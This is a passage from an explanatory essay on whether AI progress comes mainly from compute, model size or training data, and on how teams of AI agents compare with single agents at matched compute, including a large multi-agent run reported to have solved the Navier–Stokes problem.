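The two text columns in the first row add up to 49 percent, so one could describe the same result as mostly compute or as half size and half text. Ho and colleagues also couldn't tell whether models used text better because the algorithms improved or because the text improved.

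In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold saving. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and found that most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements cut it by only a factor of 7.9 at small scale, even including the switch to the Transformer. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM.

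The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew in experiments with larger models. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the part of the Transformer's loss above the minimum by about 19 percent, compared with 14 percent for the LSTM. Extending these trends to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend level for training notable models in 2023, suggests that switching to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training text reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold saving, measured on a log scale.

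Their total is uncertain because they had to extrapolate so far. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's size. If the gap between the two trends is a quarter smaller or larger than they measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Their main finding is more secure, because the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the saving across that range.

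Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since changed his mind about what it measured. He wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that much of the apparent progress in algorithms probably came from better data and from using a few inventions at larger scale. His best guess is that training becomes about ten times more efficient each year, though he thinks the figure could easily be anything from 2 to 50 times.

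Size looks most important in comparisons of the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 and estimated how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, depends on its training compute, release date and developer. It found that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

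Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the period. Progress shared by all developers had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of the compute behind large proprietary models, but leaving those models out gave similar results. They also calculated compute as 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens), so their "scaling" again includes more text.

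Below the frontier, by contrast, they found that the compute needed to score 15 percent on the same test fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, entirely because of better methods. Their example of an efficient model is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting parts out of a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. Some of its efficiency therefore came from the larger model, whose training compute the comparison leaves out.

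The most direct test of data quality is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published in September 2026. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, and measured performance on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the period, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

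This is good evidence that data matters a lot for small models, but it may not apply to the largest ones. Small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so careful selection helps them more. The recipes also include changes whose main benefit is to keep very large training runs from failing, which small runs can't show. Most of the collections are selections from the same web archive, which means that much of the improvement in "knowledge" was an improvement in selecting training text.

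None of these studies properly covers the gains from training models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes these gains as being as large as the Transformer's on some benchmarks. They depend on extra compute when the model runs and on practice tasks prepared by people or other models, so they don't fit neatly under size or accumulated knowledge.

### Why a single percentage misleads

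Model size and training text each help more when there is enough of the other, so there is no clear way to divide the improvement between them. By the corrected formula, a developer could reduce Chinchilla's loss from 1.974 to 1.90 by making both the model and its training text six times larger, which would take 36 times the compute. With the original text, the model would have to be about 900 times larger, and even an infinitely large model could not get the loss below 1.892.

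The shares also depend on which source is credited first. Patel and Han found that data and recipes together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. Multiplying their separate gains, 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes, would give 44, so the two must overlap. Crediting data first with its full factor of 12 leaves only a factor of 1.25 for recipes and gives data a 92 percent share on a log scale. Crediting recipes first with their full 3.7 reduces data's share to 52 percent. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley method does, gives 72 percent, a reasonable compromise that hides how wide the range is.

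Efficiency can also appear to improve long after the invention responsible for it. If researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer in 2017 but companies had kept increasing compute, efficiency measured against an LSTM would still have appeared to improve every year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues show this effect with a recent type of Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. As companies scale it up, its efficiency seems to grow by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about two times.

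Compute may also be needed to find such inventions. A University of Chicago team concluded in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances in algorithms took a lot of compute to develop and test. A method that looks mediocre in a small experiment could be the best one at a thousand times the scale, and researchers without the compute wouldn't know. This may be less of a problem for improving data, since researchers can compare collections of text using small models, though the best collection for a large model could be different.

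### The bitter lesson and cultural technology

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers had made the same mistake for 70 years by building their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helped for a while, but as compute became cheaper, general methods that could use more of it overtook these programs. In 1997, for example, a computer beat the world chess champion mainly through massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Sutton concluded that researchers should build systems that can discover things themselves instead of building in what people have already discovered.

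Language models support much of Sutton's argument. Developers don't program the rules of grammar into them, and the Transformer is a general method whose advantage grows with compute. But developers put far more human knowledge into the training data than they removed from the program. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that language models rely heavily on human knowledge, and that systems which learn from their own experience might eventually replace them.

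Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued nearly the opposite in *Science* in 2025. They said people should see large models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, printing, markets or bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents in the making. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model summarises what many people have written and lets anyone ask questions about it. On this view, a model seems clever largely because the people who wrote its training text were clever. Evans is also among those who now expect AI progress to come from societies of agents.

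The importance of training data fits this account well. However, a larger model has a lower loss than a smaller one trained on the same text, so it must be learning patterns that the smaller one missed. That is harder to explain if a model only stores what people wrote. Teams of agents have also solved previously unsolved problems, such as the Navier–Stokes problem. Farrell and his co-authors could reply that these solutions still recombine existing ideas. That may be true, but human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from existing ideas, so recombination would not be much of a limit on what AI can do.

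The two views conflict less than they seem to. Sutton's argument is about which learning methods succeed, and the other is about where the knowledge they learn comes from. A general method trained with enormous compute on the written record of human culture fits both. The views differ on what happens once models have read most of the useful text. Sutton would expect progress to continue through experience, as in reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers. If models mainly store and recombine culture, progress should slow unless people keep adding to that culture.

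### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

One detailed 2023 scoring of the predictions Hanson and Yudkowsky made in their debate put Hanson slightly ahead, mostly because of what each had said about compute. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson had said in 2011 that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes much of the following decade.

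Hanson also expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread between projects, while Yudkowsky thought different systems would struggle to share what they had learned. Most developers did adopt the Transformer, so an improvement by one is often useful to the rest. But Hanson also saw promise in Cyc, a project that tried to give a computer common sense by having people enter millions of facts by hand. Yudkowsky said it understood almost nothing, and language models have since far surpassed it.

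Other readers disputed this scoring. Some thought Hanson deserved less credit for predicting that content would matter, because he expected people to supply it in pieces, with many specialised tools. Instead, a single general learning method absorbed it, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Others pointed out that developers usually train a new model from scratch, and that directly merging two models tends to work only if they started from the same weights. Distillation doesn't require shared starting weights, but the student model still has to be trained. Another objection was that Yudkowsky's guess was about the compute needed to run a mind, while most of the evidence against him is about the compute needed to train one.

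Both sides could find support in game-playing systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge is easy to replace. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. DeepMind's later system for StarCraft, a much messier game, began by imitating human players.

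One of the critics asked whether modern AI chips or modern AI papers would help researchers more if sent back to 2008, and chose the papers. But Gundlach and colleagues' results with small models suggest that the papers would have disappointed researchers at first. The Transformer needed about six times less compute than the LSTM in the smallest comparison, and 26 times less in a comparison with thirty times the compute. The chips alone would also have disappointed them, because LSTMs make poorer use of extra compute. Yudkowsky was right that one change in design could matter enormously, but the Transformer needed the hardware and text that Hanson emphasised.

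## Does a team of agents do better than one agent with the same compute?

Teams of agents often beat single agents, but they usually use far more compute, and a single agent might do just as well with the same amount. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the company's research tool, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own test. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

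In Anthropic's data, single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams used about 15 times as many. A typical team used nearly four times the tokens of a typical single agent. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, and Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. But these results don't show that a single agent would have matched the team with a larger budget, since it might have filled its context window or kept searching in the wrong places. To test this, researchers have to give the single agent and the team the same compute.

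### Ways to match compute

A compute-matched comparison can give the team and the single agent the same number of tokens, cost in dollars, number of actions, or agent-hours (the number of agents times the hours each one works). Some studies instead give them the same amount of time, which favours the team because several agents do more in an hour than one.

Comparing at equal cost instead of equal time can reverse the result. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents had to build whole software projects. On one task, a team running GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.4 after four hours and a single agent scored 73.0, but at equal cost the single agent finished 6.7 points ahead. On another task, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the team led by 8.7 points even at equal cost. Extending the single agent's run on that task from 12 to 20 hours added only half a point. However, the researchers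 had chosen the task for long runs partly because teams had gained the most on it earlier, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

*RoboTeam* (2026), a test of controlling many robot arms at once, found that teams differed from a single agent almost entirely in speed. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 27 to 29 tasks whether it ran as a single agent or in any of three kinds of team. The teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast on a typical task but used more tokens. A six-hour limit would have made the teams look much more capable, because they would have completed 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent only 14.

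The comparison also depends on how the single agent spends its extra compute. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on a machine-learning problem. Its average score was 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. A team of two agents working for 6 hours each also used 12 agent-hours, and raised the average by 5.4 points. Running several independent agents and keeping the best result also did better than one long run. A fair test should compare the team with this option too, at least on tasks where a program can identify the best result.

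### Small budgets favour single agents

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The arrangements were a single agent, several agents that don't communicate, a leader with workers, peers that debate, and a hybrid in which the workers have a leader but can also message each other. Every arrangement had the same prompts, the same tools and the same total budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

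| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a leader and workers | Change with agents without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

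The changes are relative, so the best result in the table is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. Peers did slightly better than the single agent on web research (+9.2 percent) and office tasks (+5.6 percent). The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3 percent, but there were very large differences between tasks.

The financial tasks divide naturally. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. A single agent had to do these one at a time and ran out of budget before it got far into any of them. The Minecraft tasks, such as crafting the diorite wall, had no parts that were useful to give to another agent.

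Communication between agents also used up the token budget. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, with about 670 tokens for each, while the hybrid team averaged 44.3 turns, with about 110 tokens for each. The number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, which would mean about 157 turns for ten agents. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine and found that the best size depended on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while peer teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

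Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. The journal version is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), after this finding. I would not rely on the exact number, but the idea is plausible, since a team can only improve on the tasks that the single agent fails, while coordination adds overhead on all of them.

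The term behind this pattern is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The table also includes exceptions in both directions. Teams of peers beat a single agent on office tasks that the single agent already did well, while teams with a leader did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, even though the single agent did those badly.

Other researchers got similar results with different designs. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents* describes tests of four models on two sets of multi-step reasoning problems. With the same compute, a single agent almost always did at least as well as five kinds of team. The exception was very long contexts, where a single agent has trouble separating relevant information from noise.

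Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, let larger teams use more compute, which makes their negative results more striking. They had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions for three rounds. Each copy read everything said so far, so token use grew with the square of the number of agents. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse in groups than alone. Models with about 70 billion often improved up to some team size and then declined. The decline remained when the researchers padded every discussion to the same length, so long contexts alone didn't cause it.

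However, these curves are noisy because each subject had only 17 questions, repeated three times. In the padded test on abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B got 31 of 51 answers right with two agents (60.8 percent), 37 with four (72.5 percent) and 33 with eight (64.7 percent). The general finding that more discussion can hurt is more believable than any particular best team size.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of agents

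Even without the cost of talking, copies of one model add less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents that would supply as much evidence. Suppose the agents' errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The average of N answers then has an error variance of

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

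With independent agents, it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have used this correction since the 1960s, because people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers.

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
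| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A team of any size can count as no more than 1/ρ independent agents, where ρ is the correlation between the team's agents. When ρ is 0.2, the limit is five, and the first ten agents provide most of that.

Copies of a model make correlated errors because they find the same questions hard. Suppose each copy has a 40 percent chance of answering a hard question correctly and a 60 percent chance of giving the same wrong answer. One copy is right 40 percent of the time, but a majority of 101 copies is right only about 2 percent of the time. Voting would help on an easier question that each copy is more likely than not to get right. In both cases, adding votes makes the majority more likely to choose the answer that each copy already tends to give.

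The formula applies when a team averages its answers or votes on them. If a program can check each answer, the team succeeds when at least one copy is right, which happens 99.4 percent of the time with ten copies on the hard question. Mathematical proofs and code with good tests are closer to this case, which is one reason results from exam questions may not carry over to research.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, extend the formula to cases where the correlation changes with team size. The name comes from Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling together each pull less hard as the group grows. They assume that ρ = cN^(−β), which gives

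N_eff = N/(1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

Here, c sets the overall level of correlation, and β measures how quickly it falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the correlation stays constant and the effective number can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number grows only about as fast as N^β. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to team size.

They fitted this law to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in teams of up to 30. On a set of difficult arithmetic word problems, agents that saw one another's answers had a β near 0 and a c of 0.57, so their answers were never more varied than those of about 1.8 independent agents. Agents that revised their answers alone had a β of about 0.25, and 30 of them were equivalent to about six independent agents. With that β, doubling the effective number eventually takes 16 times as many agents. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the effective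 number for debating agents never exceeded about 1.2. A pilot with five agents or fewer predicted the results for 30 fairly well, but nobody has tested whether the law holds for thousands.

These figures measure how varied the answers are, which is not quite the same as how much evidence they contain. Agreement is not a problem when all the agents know the right answer, and the extra variety on the word problems came largely from different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured whether the agents were right or wrong on the same questions, the effective number had a fixed limit in every condition, with or without debate.

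In a placebo test, some agents saw their peers' answers before revising their own, some saw only their own earlier answer, and some saw answers to unrelated questions. Revising an answer improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, but seeing peers' answers added no more than 3 points. Much of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore come from giving each agent a second try, which a single agent could also be given.

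### Different models and different instructions

If correlation is the problem, a team of different agents should do better than a team of copies. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, using three small models from different developers on seven benchmarks, and found that two different agents could match or exceed 16 identical ones.

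Their explanation uses effective channels, which are sources of information that don't repeat one another. If each new channel supplies a fraction α of the information still missing, then at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty remains after K channels. With α at 0.3, that is at most 49 percent after two channels and 6 percent after eight. Sixteen copies that reason alike may provide only one or two effective channels, while two different models can provide two.

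Varying agents' instructions seems to help less than varying their models. Yang and colleagues also compared agents with different personas against agents with the same persona, using the same three models in both cases. When the agents voted on school mathematics problems, two with different personas scored 87.3 percent, below the 89.7 percent scored by 16 with the same persona. On a set of science questions, the scores were 81.8 and 84.9 percent. When the teams were the same size, different personas usually helped.

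Bertalanič and Fortuna likewise found that mixing models was the only change they tested that got past the fixed limit. But more varied teams aren't always better. The three models in Yang and colleagues' study were of similar size, whereas a developer often has one model that is clearly the best. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models under a leader, the teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. Mixed teams of peers gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

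Variety can help only if the team recognises which member is right. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* studied self-organising teams and found that agents tend to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. A developer with one excellent model and two mediocre ones may therefore do better to run the excellent one three times.

### Teams that share checked progress

The best evidence for teams comes from long tasks on which agents can measure their progress. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, Microsoft Research and Berkeley, September 2026) challenged the view that extra agents only add speed. The researchers gave identical agents a shared log and no leader. Each agent had to choose a different approach, report its results, and adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better.

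The first test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. Most of the 25 games were too hard for agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams of five agents solved 8.0 percent of games on average, compared with 2.2 percent for the best of five independent agents. It would have taken 33 independent agents to match the team.

The single agent failed the game LP85 in all 64 attempts, while teams of five solved it in 65 percent of theirs. Luck across five independent tries is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if a single agent could solve LP85 in 4.6 percent of attempts, about the highest rate that fits 64 failures, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about 21 percent of the time. A single agent given five times the usual number of actions still never got above 10 percent on LP85.

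This result is limited in two ways. The teams had the same number of actions as the independent agents but wrote nearly twice as many tokens, although independent agents would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the team to match its success rate. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra also do well on these games, so using a better model was another way to achieve what the team of five did and Sonnet 4.6 alone could not.

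The advantage also depended on the budget. When five agents shared one agent's normal number of actions, they never got past the first level of LP85 and did worse than the single agent. Across all the games, independent agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues' budget of 4,800 tokens is about 1 percent of that, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

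Park and colleagues then tried a packing problem, in which agents write a program to fit irregular pieces into the smallest rectangle. Within three hours, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, and the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. The previous record was 0.894. In the winning team, one agent thought of favouring positions where a piece touches many others, but its program was too slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message and made it fast enough to search thoroughly. A third extended it to count contact with the sides of the rectangle.

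This relay has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose a task has two steps. Agent A would need one hour for the first and five for the second, while agent B would need four hours and then two. Alone, each takes six hours. If they share their progress, A finishes the first step after one hour and B can finish the second two hours later, for a total of three. In general, if X_ij is the time agent i needs for step j, then

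T_independent = min over agents of the sum of X_ij over steps

T_team = sum over steps of the min of X_ij over agents

A team that shares each step as soon as one agent finishes it never takes longer than the fastest of the same agents working independently. Suppose a task has ten steps, each taking an agent one hour on average, with exponentially distributed times. A team of five needs two hours on average, while the fastest of five independent agents needs about 6.6. If the team's agents copy one another so much that they amount to only two independent searches, the team needs five hours. Correlation between agents slows the team down here, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on what the team can learn.

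The model assumes that agents can pass on progress without loss and know when a step is complete. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, often lacks reliable checks for intermediate steps. Teams of two succeeded on 60.7 percent of its tasks, compared with 52.5 percent for one agent and 62.4 percent for the better of two independent agents. The last figure is somewhat generous because the official grader picks the better result, and a real user might not know which to choose.

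### Many small teams instead of one large one

Sharing progress helps agents build on one another's work, but keeping them apart preserves the chance that one gets unusually lucky. Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches by running many small teams separately and keeping the best result. They tested this on 12 long, automatically scored tasks, including chip programming and formal mathematics, and gave each agent 12 hours.

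Ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27 percent higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. On two of those four tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 independent agents.

Wang and colleagues explain this with the expected best score from n separate attempts, which is roughly

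μ + σa_n

Here, μ is the average score of an attempt, σ is the spread of scores, and a_n is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. a_n rises slowly, from 1.54 for ten attempts to 2.51 for 100. On the machine-learning problem, single agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The teams' higher average more than makes up for their having fewer attempts. A team of 100 gets only one attempt, and on all four tasks teams of 100 averaged lower than teams of 64.

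The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and they often don't. For 9 of the 12 tasks, it correctly predicted whether small teams would win. The evidence for teamwork doesn't depend on the formula. With the same agent-hours, one team of ten agents beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of the 12 tasks.

### Debates inside a single model

Evans and his co-authors based their claim about debates inside reasoning models on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). That study compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems with that of similar models not trained to reason at length. Another model counted the question-and-answer exchanges, changes of perspective, disagreements and reconciliations of opposing views in each text. With length held constant, the share of answers containing question-and-answer exchanges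 was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its counterpart, and the share with changes of perspective was 21 points higher.

To test whether this causes better reasoning, the researchers changed the internal activity of a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs while it solved arithmetic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model must make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening a pattern of activity that usually accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, while suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

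They also trained small models on the same puzzles, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. Self-questioning and disagreement became more common anyway. Models that had first studied examples of dialogue learned faster than models that had studied ordinary step-by-step solutions. After 40 steps of training, the first group reached about 38 percent accuracy and the second 28 percent.

These experiments are good evidence that questioning one's own work helps, but weaker evidence that the model contains several distinct minds. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often, and checking would help a single reasoner too. Another model inferred the personalities from the text. In tests on transcripts of real debates, that model assigned words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four.

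A reasoning model already does some of what a second copy would do in a debate, such as questioning its answers, so a fair test should give the single agent the whole team's compute budget for reasoning. Many studies of debate and voting used older models that rarely question themselves, so they may overstate how much a second copy would help a current model. Debate within one model is still limited, because all the voices share the same weights and context window and have to take turns.

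### Which tasks favour teams

Teams do better on tasks whose parts can be done separately, as in financial research, or whose material is too large for one context window. A team can also do better on a task that doesn't divide if it takes many steps and agents can check each improvement, as in the packing problem. In either case, coordination must leave the agents enough budget to explore. A single agent does better on short tasks in which every step depends on the last.

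The best way to organise a team also depends on the task. The largest gain in Kim and colleagues' study came from using a leader on financial questions, which had obvious parts to assign. In Wang and colleagues' tests, putting one agent in charge of assigning work made teams worse, perhaps because nobody could know in advance which approach would succeed.

The effect of task difficulty is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that teams gained most on tasks where a single agent rarely succeeded, and gained little with a stronger model, for which some of the tasks were easy. But *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found larger gains on the easier tasks in a programming benchmark, and Li and colleagues found no gain from teams with the weakest models they tested. One possible explanation is that teams help most when a single agent can make some progress but rarely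 finishes. Agents that make no progress have nothing to share, and a team can add little when one agent usually succeeds.

Good feedback can help a single agent enough to make a team unnecessary. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, teams scored 82.0 on one task and single agents scored 71.5 when neither could see the tests used to grade their work. The single agent closed the gap when it could run some of those tests.

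## What have teams of thousands of agents achieved, and what did their number add?

The largest teams in the compute-matched tests had 100 agents. AI companies have used teams of about 1,000 to 10,000 agents to solve an open problem in mathematics, rewrite a famous proof as code and search a huge set of biological data. These runs show what large teams can do, but it is harder to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because the companies mainly wanted results and often changed several things at once.

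### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids, and engineers use them to forecast weather and design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a team of agents proved that singularities can form. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up, while the total energy stays finite.

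OpenAI started the run on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It had been training a new model for four days and wanted to see what the model could do. It set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and on some easier problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and each could message the others in its group.

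A proof of any one of four statements settles the official Navier–Stokes problem. Two are that the fluid always stays smooth, and the other two are that it can break down. OpenAI gave the two kinds to separate groups of agents, so some agents were trying to prove what others were trying to disprove.

One of the easier problems was about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force. The result surprised OpenAI's researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to read. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to that.

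The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that solved the problem had received such prompts. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

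The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so they spent most of their effort working alone. By contrast, some of the small teams that Kim and colleagues tested had little left for individual work, with only about 110 tokens per turn.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

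### What people contributed

OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and decided which versions each group should try. They also recognised that the Euler result mattered, moved the agents, and decided when the groups should learn from one another. The agents found the proof and chose what to tell the rest of their group.

OpenAI was probably right to keep the groups apart at first, since several small teams did better than one large team in Wang and colleagues' tests. The separation kept some variety between groups, and the later pooling still let a good idea reach everyone. But OpenAI didn't report a run without pooling, so the effect of pooling is unknown.

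The agents also relied heavily on the work of earlier mathematicians. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who produce a singularity by combining an infinite series of layers, each of which is a well-behaved solution of the equations. By 2023, they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force in their solution was not smooth. The prize problem requires a smooth force, and making it smooth was the main step left.

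Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked in the same direction for about a year with help from several AI models. They announced a solution to the Euler problem with a smooth force about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, although Bubeck said the company's Euler proof was completely different.

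According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned of the pair's approach before starting, and whether private material from their use of Codex had played a part. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

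Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, proposes in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians who use AI agents describe their methods as experimental scientists do, including the prompts, training data and dates. This would help settle who deserves credit and would let other people use the same methods. It would also make it easier to tell how much a team of agents worked out for itself, since a computer check shows that a proof is correct but not where its ideas came from.

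### Brown's division of the credit

Noam Brown, who has led much of the public discussion of OpenAI's multi-agent research, gives most of the credit to the model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview that Understanding AI quotes. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and 1,000 might have done nearly as well. The cost had kept OpenAI from trying a smaller run.

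The Euler result gives Brown's view some support. About 100 agents running a version of the same model solved a major problem in just over two days, so the model was powerful even without a team of thousands. But Navier–Stokes is harder because viscosity tends to smooth out the motion, and the larger team had the Euler solution to build on.

To test the 10 percent figure, OpenAI would have to run the new model on the problem with far fewer agents, and an older model with all 10,000. If both attempts failed, the result would have needed both the new model and the large team, and no percentage would describe their shares of the credit well. Dividing credit between a model's size and its training text has the same problem.

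It is also unclear what a single agent could have done. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, that would be 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for one agent. The real total was probably lower, since agents joined along the way, and much of the work must have been repetition or dead ends. But even 1 percent of those 880,000 hours would take one agent about a year, and it would have to keep track of its progress long after the early work had dropped out of its context window.

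Understanding AI suggests that Brown may mean that one instance would probably have found the proof eventually. That could be true, because the decisive ideas may have come from a few agents. In that case, solving the problem depended on the model's ability, and the number of agents determined whether it took days or years.

### How models learn to cooperate

Teams of this size would have been much less useful a year or two earlier. In June 2025, Brown compared AI systems to cavemen because they worked alone and had nothing like a civilisation. He thought developers' methods for making agents cooperate relied too much on hand-designed structures. He later explained that reasoning models had learned to reason alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

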